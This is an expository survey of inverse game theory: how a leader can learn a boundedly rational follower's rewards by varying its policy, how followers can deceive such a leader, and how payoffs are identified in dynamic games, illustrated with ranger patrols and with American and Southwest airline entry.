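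From the responses at the threshold, the bakery can learn only that the café's gain and loss are equal, so it needs a second policy to learn their size. If it sells coffee on 50% of days for a year and on 60% for another year, it can estimate both to within about 0.1. Reaching the same accuracy with the two pure policies would take about 44,000 days. PURE-Exp, a variant of PURE, uses a similar idea. When a pure policy gets almost the same response every time, the leader replaces it with an equal mix of that policy and a random one. This reduced the errors for sharp followers in the simulations, though the method became less accurate as η rose further.

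### Learning while playing for reward

A leader usually cares about its own reward while it is learning. In *Actions Speak What You Want*, Chen, Wang and Yang study this case in Markov games, where the leader announces a policy for the whole game and the follower responds by softmax. The leader sees the states, both players' actions and its own rewards. They fit a model of the follower's responses by maximum likelihood and track every model that remains plausible.

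If the leader can keep playing, it chooses the policy with the highest reward under any plausible model. The town might then play music every evening, which would earn 0.73 if the van followed music. If the van avoided music, its responses would soon rule out the model in which it follows music, and the town would stop playing it. If the leader has only old records, it chooses the policy whose lowest plausible reward is highest. The town would then keep playing music half the time, as it would under Lazzati and Metelli's rule.

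The paper proves that the leader's total loss in the first setting grows more slowly than the number of games, so its average loss per game approaches zero. In the second, the loss is bounded by an amount that depends on how well the records cover the relevant behaviour. These results hold whether or not followers plan ahead, but the algorithms are computationally efficient only for followers who consider just the immediate reward, in games with a linear structure. The guarantees concern the leader's reward, so the leader has no reason to keep exploring once no other policy is better under any plausible model, even if it still doesn't know parts of the follower's reward.

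Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, study players who choose from a continuous range, such as prices. The leader knows η and the form of the follower's cost function but not its parameters. In their first method, the leader repeatedly takes the action most informative under its current estimate, then updates the estimate by maximum likelihood. The estimate converges to the true parameters, with errors that approach a normal distribution. Their second method also accounts for the leader's own costs, and when costs are quadratic, the leader's actions converge to the best ones. Bergerault and colleagues point out that these guarantees apply only as the number of rounds grows without bound, so a leader can't use them to work out how many rounds it needs.

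When the follower chooses from a continuous range of actions, its errors may not help the leader learn its reward. Suppose a guest house wants to charge a fraction θ of the price u at the hotel next door, and its loss is the squared difference between its price and θu. Under softmax, its prices follow a normal distribution around θu with variance 1/(2η), so each price gives Fisher information 2ηu² about θ, which grows without limit as the guest house becomes more rational (higher η). A perfectly rational guest house would reveal θ with a single price, so the benefit of errors in Wu and colleagues' setting comes from the follower having only a few distinct actions.

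### Followers who answer falsely

All these methods assume that the follower doesn't try to influence what the leader learns. Even the followers who plan ahead in Chen, Wang and Yang's model take the announced policy as given and ignore how their responses will affect later policies. A follower who knows that the leader is studying it may do better by acting as if it had a different reward.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example whose payoffs fit a town charging a food van for its pitch. The town announces the share of days on which it will charge, and each day the van decides whether to come without knowing if it will be charged. The town gets 1 if it charges and the van comes, and 0 otherwise. The van gets 1 if it comes and pays nothing, 0 if it comes and pays, and 0.2 if it trades elsewhere. A perfectly rational,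 honest van comes as long as the town charges on no more than 80% of days. The town therefore charges on 80% of days, which earns it 0.8 on average and leaves the van 0.2.

Now suppose the van acts as if trading elsewhere were worth 0.99. It stays away whenever the town charges on more than 1% of days, so the town settles on 1%. The van now gets 0.99 and the town 0.01. But while the town is experimenting, the van loses reward by staying away. If the town tries charging on half of all days, the van loses 0.3 a day. Over a hundred such days it loses 30, which it recovers in 38 days once the town has settled on 1%. Deception therefore benefits the follower when the leader experiments briefly and then keeps its policy for a long time.

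The town can't detect the lie by checking whether the van's choices are consistent, because a van that really had the better alternative would make the same choices. Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, a follower who knows the leader's rewards can efficiently compute a false reward that gets it the best result deception can achieve, or a result arbitrarily close to it. Softmax errors don't protect the leader either, since a follower can make errors at the rate the false reward would produce.

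However, the follower can't push the leader below the amount the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the example, that amount is 0. If the town could rent the pitch to a newsstand for 0.3 a day, the van's best strategy would be to pretend that its alternative was worth just under 0.7. The town would then charge the van on slightly more than 30% of days. A good outside option therefore limits how much the leader loses to the deception, even if the leader never discovers it.

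A leader can do more if it knows which rewards the follower might have. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) considers an agency that patrols one of two wildlife areas while a poacher raids one. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each cell below gives the agency's reward, then type A's, then type B's.

| | Poacher raids area 1 | Poacher raids area 2 |
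|---|---|---|
| Agency patrols area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Agency patrols area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against an honest type A, the agency should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher, and patrolling area 1 very slightly less makes him raid it, which gives the agency a reward of 0.5. Against type B, the agency should patrol each area half the time, for a reward of 0. But if type A imitates type B, the agency will patrol each area half the time and the poacher will get 1 by raiding area 1. The agency then averages 0 across the two types instead of 0.25.

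Gan and colleagues' remedy is for the agency to commit in advance to a response to each type. If the poacher behaves like type B, the agency patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, so a real type B prefers to raid area 2. This lowers the agency's reward against type B by only 0.005. A type A who kept imitating type B would also have to raid area 2 and lose 1/3 on average, so he prefers to be honest and get 0. The agency's average reward recovers to 0.2475.

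This works only if the poacher has to keep up the imitation. If he can drop it once the agency has fixed its patrols, he can raid area 1 and still get a payoff of almost 1. The agency must therefore keep watching and be ready to change its patrols.

Finding the best set of commitments is also hard in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can choose its policy for each type at random and requires that honesty be every type's best option. Even then, the leader needs a complete list of the follower's possible rewards and the probability of each, and a leader trying to learn an unknown reward will often have neither.

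## Rangers who vary their patrols to learn what poachers want

PURE fixes the leader's trial policies almost entirely in advance. Bergerault and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses each policy based on the follower's responses so far, and they bound the leader's loss after a finite number of rounds. They test it on a simulated game between rangers and poachers.

### The park

The game comes from a collection that Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) built in *GUARD* to test game-solving algorithms. Researchers can reconstruct a park's map and patrol routes, but they rarely know the values that real defenders assign to their targets. Random payoffs are a poor substitute because they make the leader's task too easy. If each player has 23 actions and every payoff is a random number between 0 and 1, a leader facing a perfectly rational follower can earn 0.96 on average just by committing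 to its best single action.

For Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, Krever and colleagues derived the values from 3,183 positions recorded by GPS collars on six elephants between 2002 and 2007. Places where the collars recorded more positions are worth more to a poacher.

Bergerault and colleagues divide the park into a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers commit to a probability for each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher responds by raiding one cell. If v is the value of a cell and c is the fraction of it that a schedule covers, the reward has three features: c, v and c × v. The learner knows these features but not their weights, which are 0, 1 and −2/3. Apart from a scale factor, the poacher's reward is therefore

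v × (1 − 2c/3),

so even full coverage leaves the poacher a third of a cell's value. While the algorithm is learning, the game is zero-sum, and the rangers' reward is the poacher's with the sign reversed.

The simulated poachers choose by softmax with η of about 2.165, and rewards range from 0 to at most 1, so they are at most nine times as likely to choose the most attractive cell as the least attractive one. The learner's model uses the same softmax rule and the same η, so it can differ from the simulated poachers only in the three weights.

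A single patrol mix may be enough to determine those weights, because each mix gives 22 equations for only three unknowns. They would not be enough if the mix covered every cell equally, because the poachers' choices would then reveal how much they value animals but not how coverage changes that value. But patrols that start from a base cover some cells more than others, so the impossibility result for a single fixed policy probably doesn't apply here, and varying the patrols mainly makes the estimates more precise.

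### Choosing the next patrol

The algorithm has four steps:

1. In a warm-up phase, the rangers run a planned set of schedules and record where the poachers go.
2. The learner finds the weights that make all the recorded raids most likely, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.
3. It chooses the patrol mix whose next response should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most.
4. The rangers adopt that mix, observe one raid, and return to step 2.

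The third step uses Fisher information. In the previous section this was a single number, η²p(1 − p), because only one gap was unknown. With several weights it becomes a matrix,

I_μ(ω) = η² × Cov(ψ_μ(b)),

where ω is the list of weights, ψ_μ(b) is the average features of the follower's action b under the leader's policy μ, and the covariance is over the follower's choices. A patrol mix is informative about a weight if the cells differ in the corresponding feature and the poachers often choose different cells.

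Suppose a small reserve has two areas, and the rangers guard one of them each night. The north has one more unit of animals than the south. If the rangers guard the north on a share q of nights, a poacher's average gain from raiding the north instead of the south is

θ₁ + θ₂ × (2q − 1),

where θ₁ is the weight on animals and θ₂ the weight on coverage. Let the true weights be 1 and −1, and let η = 2.

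| Patrol | Raids in the north | Information about θ₁ | Information about θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North every night | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each area on half of all nights | 88% | 0.42 | 0 |
| South every night | 98% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Rangers learn nothing about θ₂ from the even split because both areas get the same coverage. They learn the most from guarding the north because it leaves the poachers undecided. However, from either one-sided patrol alone they would learn only a combination of the weights, the sum if they guard the north and the difference if they guard the south.

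To account for what it already knows, the learner adds up the information from all past rounds in a matrix G. It then chooses the μ that maximises

Trace(G⁻¹ I_μ(ω̂)),

where ω̂ is the current estimate. Dividing by G means that new information counts for more where the learner has little. Suppose the rangers have split their nights evenly for 100 nights and the estimates are 1 for θ₁ and, for want of evidence, 0 for θ₂. With a small constant of 1 added to the diagonal of G so that it has an inverse, another night of the even split scores 0.01, while guarding either area every night scores 0.43. If the estimate of θ₂ then moves to −1, the rule favours guarding the north for roughly the next hundred nights before it returns to other mixes.

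The warm-up can't use this rule because it starts with no estimate. Instead, the learner plans as if the poachers chose cells at random, and divides the warm-up among schedules to limit the uncertainty about the response to any patrol. Such a plan never needs mixed patrols, but its assumption of random choice becomes less accurate as η grows.

The rangers' own reward doesn't appear in the rule. The learner tries to predict how poachers will respond to every possible patrol mix, including mixes the rangers would never want to use. This is wasteful for rangers with a single settled objective, but useful if they expect their priorities to change. The rule also doesn't account for the reward the rangers give up while they experiment. The method of Chen, Wang and Yang counts this loss, whereas the guarantee here covers only the policy chosen at the end.

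### From estimation error to lost reward

To justify the rule, Bergerault and colleagues bound the leader's loss in terms of the error in the estimated weights. By the earlier three-part split, the loss is at most the sum of two errors in the leader's predicted reward, one at the truly best policy μ* and the other at μ̂, the best policy under the estimate. Each error is at most R_max, the largest size of the leader's reward, times the total change in the follower's choice probabilities when the estimated weights replace the true ones.

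Let h(b) be the error in the average reward of action b. As the weights move from the estimate to the truth, the log-probability of b changes in proportion to η times the difference between h(b) and its average over the follower's choices. The rate at which the probabilities change is therefore at most η times the standard deviation of h. Adding up the changes gives the lemma,

SubOpt(μ̂) ≤ 2 R_max × χ × η × sd(h),

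where the right-hand side is taken at μ* or μ̂, whichever gives the larger value, and the standard deviation uses the follower's predicted choices there. The factor χ is close to 1 for small errors, and it is 1.3 when the error in the gap between two actions is as large as 1/η.

The product η × sd(h) is also the size of the estimation error as measured by the Fisher information matrix. Errors that reduce the leader's reward could therefore be detected from responses at μ* and μ̂. In the two-area reserve, a mistake about θ₂ does not change predictions for the even split, but it matters to rangers considering guarding only the north.

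The bound can be very loose. When the bakery estimated the café's rewards as 0.9 instead of 1, it lost less than a thousandth of a unit, but the lemma's bound was about 0.56. The bakery's best policy was an interior mix, where its reward hardly changes with a small shift in policy, so the loss was proportional to the square of the error. The lemma's bound is proportional to the error, which is the best scaling that holds for all games.

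### How quickly the loss can fall

If K is the number of observed responses and d is the number of weights, Bergerault and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are weights in some game for which the expected loss is at least

R_max √(d/K) / 44.

This requires at least 32 weights and at least 4d responses, and the allowed rewards must be large enough to include the example in the proof. In that example, the leader has d actions and gets R_max when the follower takes its second action. One of the leader's actions makes the follower slightly more likely to prefer that second action, and the others have no effect. The leader has to find out which of its actions has this effect, but K responses spread over d actions leave some action with too few responses to detect such a small effect.

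The effect in the example shrinks as K grows, so each value of K has its own hard game. With 32 weights and 3,200 responses, the bound is 0.0023 times R_max. A leader that never used the right action would lose only about 0.0125 times R_max in that game. If the game stays fixed as data accumulate, the loss can fall much faster than 1/√K.

For their own algorithm, they prove that after the warm-up and K further rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most of order

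R_max √( d (dηS + d + log(1/δ)) / K ),

apart from logarithmic factors, where S limits the length of the weight vector. If η, S and δ are fixed, this is of order d/√K. It agrees with the lower bound in K but is larger by a factor of √d.

The d in d/√K is the product of two factors of √d. One comes from estimating d weights. The other comes from having d directions to explore, which leaves uncertainty of order √(d/K) after K well-chosen rounds.

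The paper also states that a standard argument gives an expected loss of order √(d/K), which would match the lower bound in d as well. The theorem doesn't seem to imply this, because averaging over δ removes the term log(1/δ) but leaves d and dηS inside the square root, so the bound on the expected loss is still of order d/√K. A sharper proof might remove the extra factor of √d, which is only 1.7 with three weights but 5.7 with 32.

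The warm-up is the bigger obstacle. Its length is of order

ηS exp(2ηS) |B| d² log(1/δ),

where |B| is the number of follower actions. The exponential allows for sharp followers, who may almost never take some actions, so that schedules planned for random poachers produce little information. Bergerault and colleagues note that earlier work on similar choice models has the same dependence.

The warm-up for the Lobéké game would take about 15 million poacher actions, using the constants in the proof, δ = 0.05, and S equal to the true length of the weight vector (about 1.2). An observer who allowed for S = 2 would need more than thirty times as many. After the warm-up, nearly 40 million more actions would be needed before the bound fell below the largest possible loss. The theorem establishes how the loss shrinks in the long run, but it guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiments, which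 used a warm-up of 50 actions or none.

### What the simulations found

Bergerault and colleagues compared six ways of learning the weights, each over 50 simulated runs with up to 1,600 poacher actions.

| Method | Patrols during learning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Chosen for information | Maximum likelihood |
| Online random | A new random mix each round | Maximum likelihood |
| Fixed random | One random mix throughout | Maximum likelihood |
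| Fixed expert | The rangers' best mix against the true poachers | Maximum likelihood |
| Follower-only | Quantal response equilibrium | Least squares on poachers' choices |
| Zero-sum | Quantal response equilibrium | Least squares on both players' choices |

The last three methods had an advantage because they learned from rangers who already played well against the true poachers. An agency that doesn't know what poachers want has no such data. The zero-sum method, adapted from Liao and colleagues, also had twice as many observations, because it used one ranger action for every poacher action.

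On the training objective, the active method roughly matched or beat all the others, but its advantage over the fixed-expert method was small. The lemma suggests this is because the leader needs accurate predictions at its best mix for that objective, which is exactly the mix the fixed expert used during the observations. The warm-up made little difference.

The active method did clearly better when the rangers kept the recovered reward but changed their objective. Being able to reuse the reward in this way is the main practical reason to learn it instead of only a good patrol. In the two-area reserve, rangers who know both weights can predict, without new observations, that guarding the north every night limits the north to 50% of raids. If a rare animal moves into the south, they can also predict that guarding the south will cut the south's share to 2%. Rangers with records of only the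 even split couldn't make either prediction.

For the new objectives, each cell b got a random priority z(b) between −1 and 1, and the rangers' reward became

(2c − 1) × z(b),

where b is the raided cell and c is its coverage. From 500 such objectives, Bergerault and colleagues selected ten that differed as much as possible. The active method had a lower average loss on these than the fixed-expert methods and the two random ones. They chose its settings by how well the reward transferred, but used separate objectives and runs for that choice.

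These objectives are a demanding test of prediction, but an odd description of what rangers want. About half of the randomly drawn priorities are negative, and when a cell has a negative priority, the rangers gain if poachers raid it while it is unguarded and lose if poachers raid it while it is guarded. The result is good evidence that varied patrols produce a more reusable reward in this model, but weaker evidence of how much they would help a park whose priorities shift in ordinary ways, such as towards a breeding area or a tourist route.

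Choosing patrols for information matters more when most patrols reveal nothing. Bergerault and colleagues show this with the game described earlier in which only the leader's first action affects the follower's reward. If the leader plays that action with probability q, the information in each response is

η² q² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the follower takes its second action. With η = 2 and a true weight of 1, always playing the first action gives 0.42. Dividing play evenly among ten actions gives 0.01, and dividing it among a hundred gives 0.0001. Random exploration therefore becomes roughly a hundred times less efficient when the number of actions grows tenfold. In 100 simulated runs, the active method learned the weight quickly, while the two random methods fell further behind as the number of actions grew. The game was designed to have this property, and the Lobéké game,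 where most patrol mixes are informative, shows a smaller benefit.

### Real poachers

The simulated poachers know the current patrol mix, respond to it at once, and always raid somewhere. The rangers see every raid. Research on real parks casts doubt on all four assumptions. It is also an open question whether human attackers choose by softmax.

*Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found that increased patrols in one region reduced poaching there in the next period, and that poachers moved to neighbouring regions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports the same pattern in data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In every dataset, poaching was lower in areas that had been patrolled more in the past and higher in areas whose surroundings had been patrolled more.

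A delay could badly mislead a learner that keeps changing its patrols. Suppose the rangers in the two-area reserve guard the north and the south in alternate months, and the poachers respond to the previous month's patrol. In months when the rangers guard the north, 98% of raids are in the north, and in the other months 50% are. A learner that assumes an immediate response obtains

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2

θ₁ − θ₂ = 0,

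so it estimates both weights as 1. It has the wrong sign for θ₂ and concludes that patrols attract poachers, although its model fits the records perfectly. Rangers who wanted to protect the north would then guard the south, and 98% of raids would be in the north instead of 50%.

Missing observations also cause errors. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) uses a model in which rangers' chance of detecting poaching in a cell depends on how much they patrol it. Suppose the rangers in the two-area reserve are four times as likely to find a raid in the area they guard. When they guard the north and raids are evenly divided, 80% of the raids they find are in the north. Combining these records with those from guarding the south gives an estimate of −0.31 for θ₂ instead of −1, so patrols appear to deter poachers much less than they do. If the rangers were eight times as likely to find such raids, the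 estimate would have the wrong sign. More data wouldn't correct either error, but a model that included the detection rates could, provided the rangers knew them.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* also gives each poacher the choice of not attacking. Softmax choices among cells reveal only differences in reward between those cells, but someone deciding whether to poach at all compares the reward from poaching with the income from other work. The learner therefore has to recover that comparison too. Two poachers who choose identically among the 23 cells could still differ in whether they give up when patrols increase across the whole park.

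It is also unclear how poachers would learn about frequent changes in the patrol mix. According to *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), they generally don't watch the rangers extensively before they act. The active method may choose a new mix after every raid, so poachers who judged patrols from experience would respond to an average of many past mixes. Rangers could instead keep each mix for a season and update the estimate only between seasons. This would give poachers time to notice the change, and a few well-chosen mixes might be enough because there are only three weights to learn. But the proof assumes an update after every response, and a longer trial gives poachers who understand its purpose more opportunity to mislead the rangers. The animals would also be somewhat less protected for a whole season, because the patrols would be chosen partly for what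 they reveal.

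## Airlines deciding whether to serve a route

Each raid in the rangers' game starts from the same position as the last, but an airline's decision about whether to fly a route this quarter also affects its position next quarter. Flying now may secure gates and staff that make flying later cheaper. The airline's choices therefore reflect both the reward it gets now and the value of the position it will reach. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, ask what an observer has to see to separate the two when a rival is also choosing.

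They find two obstacles. The first is that rewards can move between states without changing any choice. Overcoming this generally takes data from a second law of motion, the rule by which today's state and actions determine tomorrow's state. The second is that the observer sees only averages over the rival's policy, so data on more of the rival's policies are needed.

### A cost that can change places

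This example leaves out the rival for now. Suppose an airline needs a gate at a busy airport. It gets one by starting service, and the airport takes back any gate that goes unused for a quarter. The airline chooses by softmax over current and future rewards, with η = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.9. It flies in 75% of quarters when it has a gate and starts flying in 33% of quarters when it has none.

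Both of these reward tables fit that record exactly:

| | Getting a gate costs 1.8 | Leaving a gate unused costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a gate, flies | 0.2 | 0 |
| Has a gate, does not fly | 0 | −2 |
| Has no gate, starts flying | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Has no gate, stays out | 0 | 0 |

In the first table, flying earns 0.2 a quarter after an initial outlay of 1.8. In the second, the gate is free, only the first quarter makes a profit, and the airline pays 2 when it stops. An airline that starts, flies for n quarters and then stops gets the same discounted total under both tables, 0.2 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, so it has no reason to behave differently under one than under the other.

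The general form of this change is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′),

where h is any number attached to each state and P is the law of motion. Here h is −2 with a gate and 0 without one. The airline receives h(s) whatever it does. It gives up the discounted value of h(s′) this quarter and gets it back next quarter, so the change cancels out of every comparison between actions.

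This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax agent under one known transition law, no other change to the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards, but the choice probabilities give only n(k − 1) equations, so one number per state remains free even with unlimited data and a known η.

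### A second law of motion

Suppose the same airline also flies from an airport that lets it keep unused gates. Once it has a gate there, its position next quarter is the same whether or not it flies, so its choice depends only on the current reward. The first table predicts that it will fly in 55% of quarters when it has a gate, and the second predicts 88%. An observer with records from both airports can tell which table is right.

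Cao and colleagues prove that a single agent's behavior under two transition laws is enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if the laws differ enough. Behavior under two different discount factors can also be enough.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for whether the two laws differ enough. For each law, they write equations for how a value attached to each state would shift the rewards, then put the two sets of equations side by side in one matrix. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the gate example the rank is 3, as required.

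The test assumes that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. If the charge of 2 were for losing a gate instead of leaving it unused, the airline wouldn't incur it at the second airport. With the other rewards shifted to match, both tables would predict 55%, and observing more airports couldn't distinguish them. An observer therefore has to know what triggers a cost before using a change in the law of motion to measure it.

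Rolland and colleagues show that if the state includes a variable the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or overall demand, the reward cannot be fully identified, however many environments the agent is observed in and whatever their laws. An airline's choices won't show whether it values quarters of high demand for their own sake, because it can't bring them about. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features can help. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, including productivity shocks outside the firm's control, this assumption, with three features, was enough to recover the reward exactly.

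A recovered reward can be unsafe to use even when the rank condition holds. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, but under both observed laws its actions have almost no effect on where it goes next. Its choices are therefore nearly random, and a reward with the sign reversed explains them almost as well as the true one. The rank condition still holds as long as actions have any effect at all under one of the laws.

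Under a new law that lets the agent move permanently to the better state, a policy trained on the reversed reward tries to stay away from it. The policy loses about 4.81 out of a possible 16.2. (The formula printed for the new law gives a loss of only about 1.1, but the reported figure matches the law described here.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how much the shaping changes allowed by two laws differ. If these differ enough, a reward that explains both agents' behaviour well enough will also work under any other law. A reward learned from one agent can still work if the law changes slightly.

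### A rival whose policy has to vary

Suppose the airline is American, and Southwest decides each quarter whether to serve the same route. As with the goalkeepers, American's choices depend on an average over what Southwest does. In a game over time, a reward can also be impossible to recover from those choices because this average is the same in every state.

Suppose Southwest's presence hurts American's other business, lowering American's reward by 2 in quarters when American has a gate and by 1 when it doesn't, whether or not American flies the route. American's rewards are otherwise those in the first gate table. Here is how American would behave against three Southwest policies at the airport that takes back unused gates.

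| Southwest serves when American has a gate | Southwest serves when American has no gate | Average loss with a gate | Average loss without a gate | American flies when it has a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 59% |

Against the first two policies, American behaves exactly as it would if Southwest did it no harm. Its average loss is the same in both states, so it can't reduce the loss by getting or giving up a gate. A second law of motion wouldn't help the observer, because it would only change how often American reached each state. Against the third policy, American loses an extra 0.5 a quarter when it has a gate, and it flies less often.

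The example has eight rewards, one for each combination of American's state, American's action and Southwest's action. Each pairing of a law with a rival policy gives the observer two equations, one per state. The table shows how many independent numbers remain unknown when the observer uses the two airports and the policies above.

| | First two rival policies | All three rival policies |
|---|---|---|
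| One law of motion | 4 | 2 |
| Two laws of motion | 2 | 1 |

Two laws and three policies give twelve equations of rank 7, which leaves only the constant undetermined. Adding policies under a single law always leaves at least 2 unknowns, because potential shaping works whatever policy Southwest follows. Adding laws with only two policies also leaves at least 2, because of losses like the one above.

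Why three policies? A reward that ignores American's own action has four numbers here, one for each state and action of Southwest. It stays hidden if its average is the same in both states, and each rival policy turns that into one equation. Three equations are needed to leave only the constant. With M states and B combinations of rivals' actions, Liu and Lin show that the number of policies must be at least

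(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up.

The number of policies needed becomes impractical with several rivals. Five airlines that each serve a route or not have 32 combinations of actions, so the observer needs at least 33 policies. If each rival's presence has its own effect, seven policies are enough in a game with at least six states. If only the number of active rivals matters, and its effect is linear, three policies are enough in a game with at least two states. Restrictions like these can also make one law of motion sufficient, though the observer may then need more policies.

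### Identified but barely measured

Suppose Southwest serves the route 50.0% of the time in one group of markets and 50.1% in another, whether or not American has a gate. In a third group, it serves the route 50.2% of the time when American has a gate and 50.0% when it doesn't. With two laws of motion, these policies satisfy the rank condition, so unlimited data would determine every reward up to a constant. But the policies are so similar that a realistic amount of data would reveal almost nothing about how American responds to Southwest.

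The town had the same problem when it compared music on 50% and 51% of evenings. In a one-step version of the airline game with η = 1, suppose American flies about half the time and the observer wants to estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, how much Southwest's presence changes American's gain from flying. The observer needs about 200 million quarters of data under each of two Southwest policies if Southwest serves the route 50.0% of the time under one and 50.2% under the other, but only about 2,200 under each if it serves the route 20% and 80% of the time.

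Liu and Lin measure how close the observed policies are with a policy radius, ρ, which is the largest distance between any rival's policy and a common baseline. The distance adds up how much the probability of each action differs from the baseline. If the largest difference is between a 50% and a 55% chance of serving the route, ρ is 0.1, because the chance of serving rises by 0.05 and the chance of not serving falls by 0.05.

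They then consider the direction in which a change of reward has the least effect on choices, ignoring the constant. The size of that effect, the smallest singular value of the equations, is at most

κ ρᵈ,

where κ doesn't depend on the laws of motion or on the number of policies. The exponent d is the largest number of rivals whose actions matter jointly. It is 1 if each rival has a separate effect and 2 if the effect of one rival depends on whether another is present.

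The exponent comes from the fact that rivals choose independently given the current state. Suppose American gets 1 when two rivals make the same choice and −1 when they make different ones. If they serve with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the average is

(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

This is zero when both are at 50%, and it stays zero if only one of them changes its policy. If both move to 55%, it rises to only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, whereas an effect that depends on a single rival would change by 0.1.

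The data needed for a given precision grows at least in proportion to 1/ρ²ᵈ. Reducing the variation in rivals' policies to a tenth therefore multiplies the data needed by at least 100 when d = 1 and by at least 10,000 when d = 2. Observing more laws doesn't change this. A reward that is the same for all of American's actions can affect its choices only through the future, and if the rivals' policies hardly vary, the future is nearly as good in one state as in another.

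In Liu and Lin's simulations with one rival, the best-measured reward that depended on the rival had a wider confidence interval than the best-measured reward that didn't. The interval was twice as wide at ρ = 0.6 and 25 times as wide at ρ = 0.05.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also be too narrow because they ignore error in the estimated laws and rival policies. With two rivals and 500 simulated markets, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% to 84% of the time. Liu and Lin instead test each candidate reward and keep those the test doesn't reject, allowing for error in everything they estimated. This Anderson–Rubin method doesn't require the reward to be well measured. In the simulations, its coverage was close to 95% with 8,000 markets but lower with 500.

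### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin apply this method to American and Southwest on routes between the forty largest US cities from 2016 to 2019. They count an airline as serving a route in a quarter if it made at least twelve departures. The sample has 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes where both airlines appear. The state combines three levels of demand with whether each airline served the route in the previous quarter, giving 12 states and 48 unknown rewards for American.

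To get different rival policies, they divide the data into six groups, using two time periods and three ranges of route distance. But Southwest is active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so there are few observations of American without it. (An appendix puts Southwest's activity at about half in a panel of the same two airlines, and the preprint doesn't reconcile the figures.)

The equations have rank 42, compared with the 47 needed to determine everything but a constant. The structure of the model accounts for all six missing dimensions:

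- One is the constant.
- Two are preferences among the three demand levels. The model assumes that the airlines don't affect demand, so American's choices can't reveal these preferences.
- Three are shifts like the one between the two gate tables. The state records what the airlines did last quarter, and this follows from their actions in the same way on every route, so the data contain no second law for it.

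Even the rewards that the equations determine are poorly measured. Liu and Lin report them in logit units, which are rewards multiplied by η. In these units, American's observed choices span a range of 8.9, roughly the difference between serving a route 1% of the time and 99% of the time. The interval for the best-measured reward that depends on Southwest is 52.7 units wide. Narrowing it to 8.9 would take about 35 times as much independent data. The data are also consistent with a model in which Southwest has no effect on American.

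Much of the apparent variation in Southwest's policy may be noise. The typical combination of group and state has only eight observations, and in three of Liu and Lin's five ways of dividing the data, Southwest's policy varied no more than it would by chance. The groups also differ in ways that affect American's rewards directly. Jet fuel, for example, was 36% more expensive in the later period. The method assumes that American's rewards are the same in every group, so the effects of such differences could look like responses to Southwest.

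Liu and Lin therefore present the exercise as a check on what such data can measure, not as an estimate of Southwest's effect. It is convincing as a check. An analyst who reported only the rank would conclude that most of American's rewards were known.

### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't determine a reward may still be able to predict how behaviour will change. In the earlier example of a lone airline at an airport that takes back unused gates, the city might pay the airline a subsidy worth 0.5 units of reward for every quarter it flies. Both gate tables then predict that the airline will fly in 86% of quarters when it has a gate, up from 75%, and start flying in 51% of quarters when it doesn't, up from 33%. The predictions match because adding the same payment to both tables leaves the difference between them unchanged, and that difference never affects choice under the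 existing law of motion.

If the airport instead decides to let airlines keep unused gates, the predictions diverge.

| | Now | New rule, if getting a gate costs 1.8 | New rule, if leaving a gate unused costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies when it has a gate | 75% | 55% | 88% |
| Starts flying when it has none | 33% | 47% | 24% |

The observer can't even predict whether the airline will use its gate more or less under the new rule. The rule changes the law of motion, and the shift between the tables cancels out only under the old law.

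Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for which new laws are safe. If observing the agent under the new law would not rule out any more rewards, every reward that fits the existing data leads to the right policy under that law. Otherwise, some reward that fits the data will lead to a worse policy. In their investment model without known features, data from two levels of volatility in the productivity shock left much of the reward undetermined, but the firm's behaviour was still predictable at a third level at least fifteen times as high as either.

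With a rival, predictions also depend on what the rival will do. Suppose an observer has records from both airports, but only for the first two of Southwest's policies in the earlier table. The observer can't tell whether Southwest's presence lowers American's reward. If Southwest left the route, American would fly 75% of the time when it had a gate, whether or not Southwest's presence had lowered its reward. If Southwest served the route every quarter, American would fly 75% of the time if the presence had no effect on its reward, but only 42% if it lowered the reward by 2 with a gate and 1 without.

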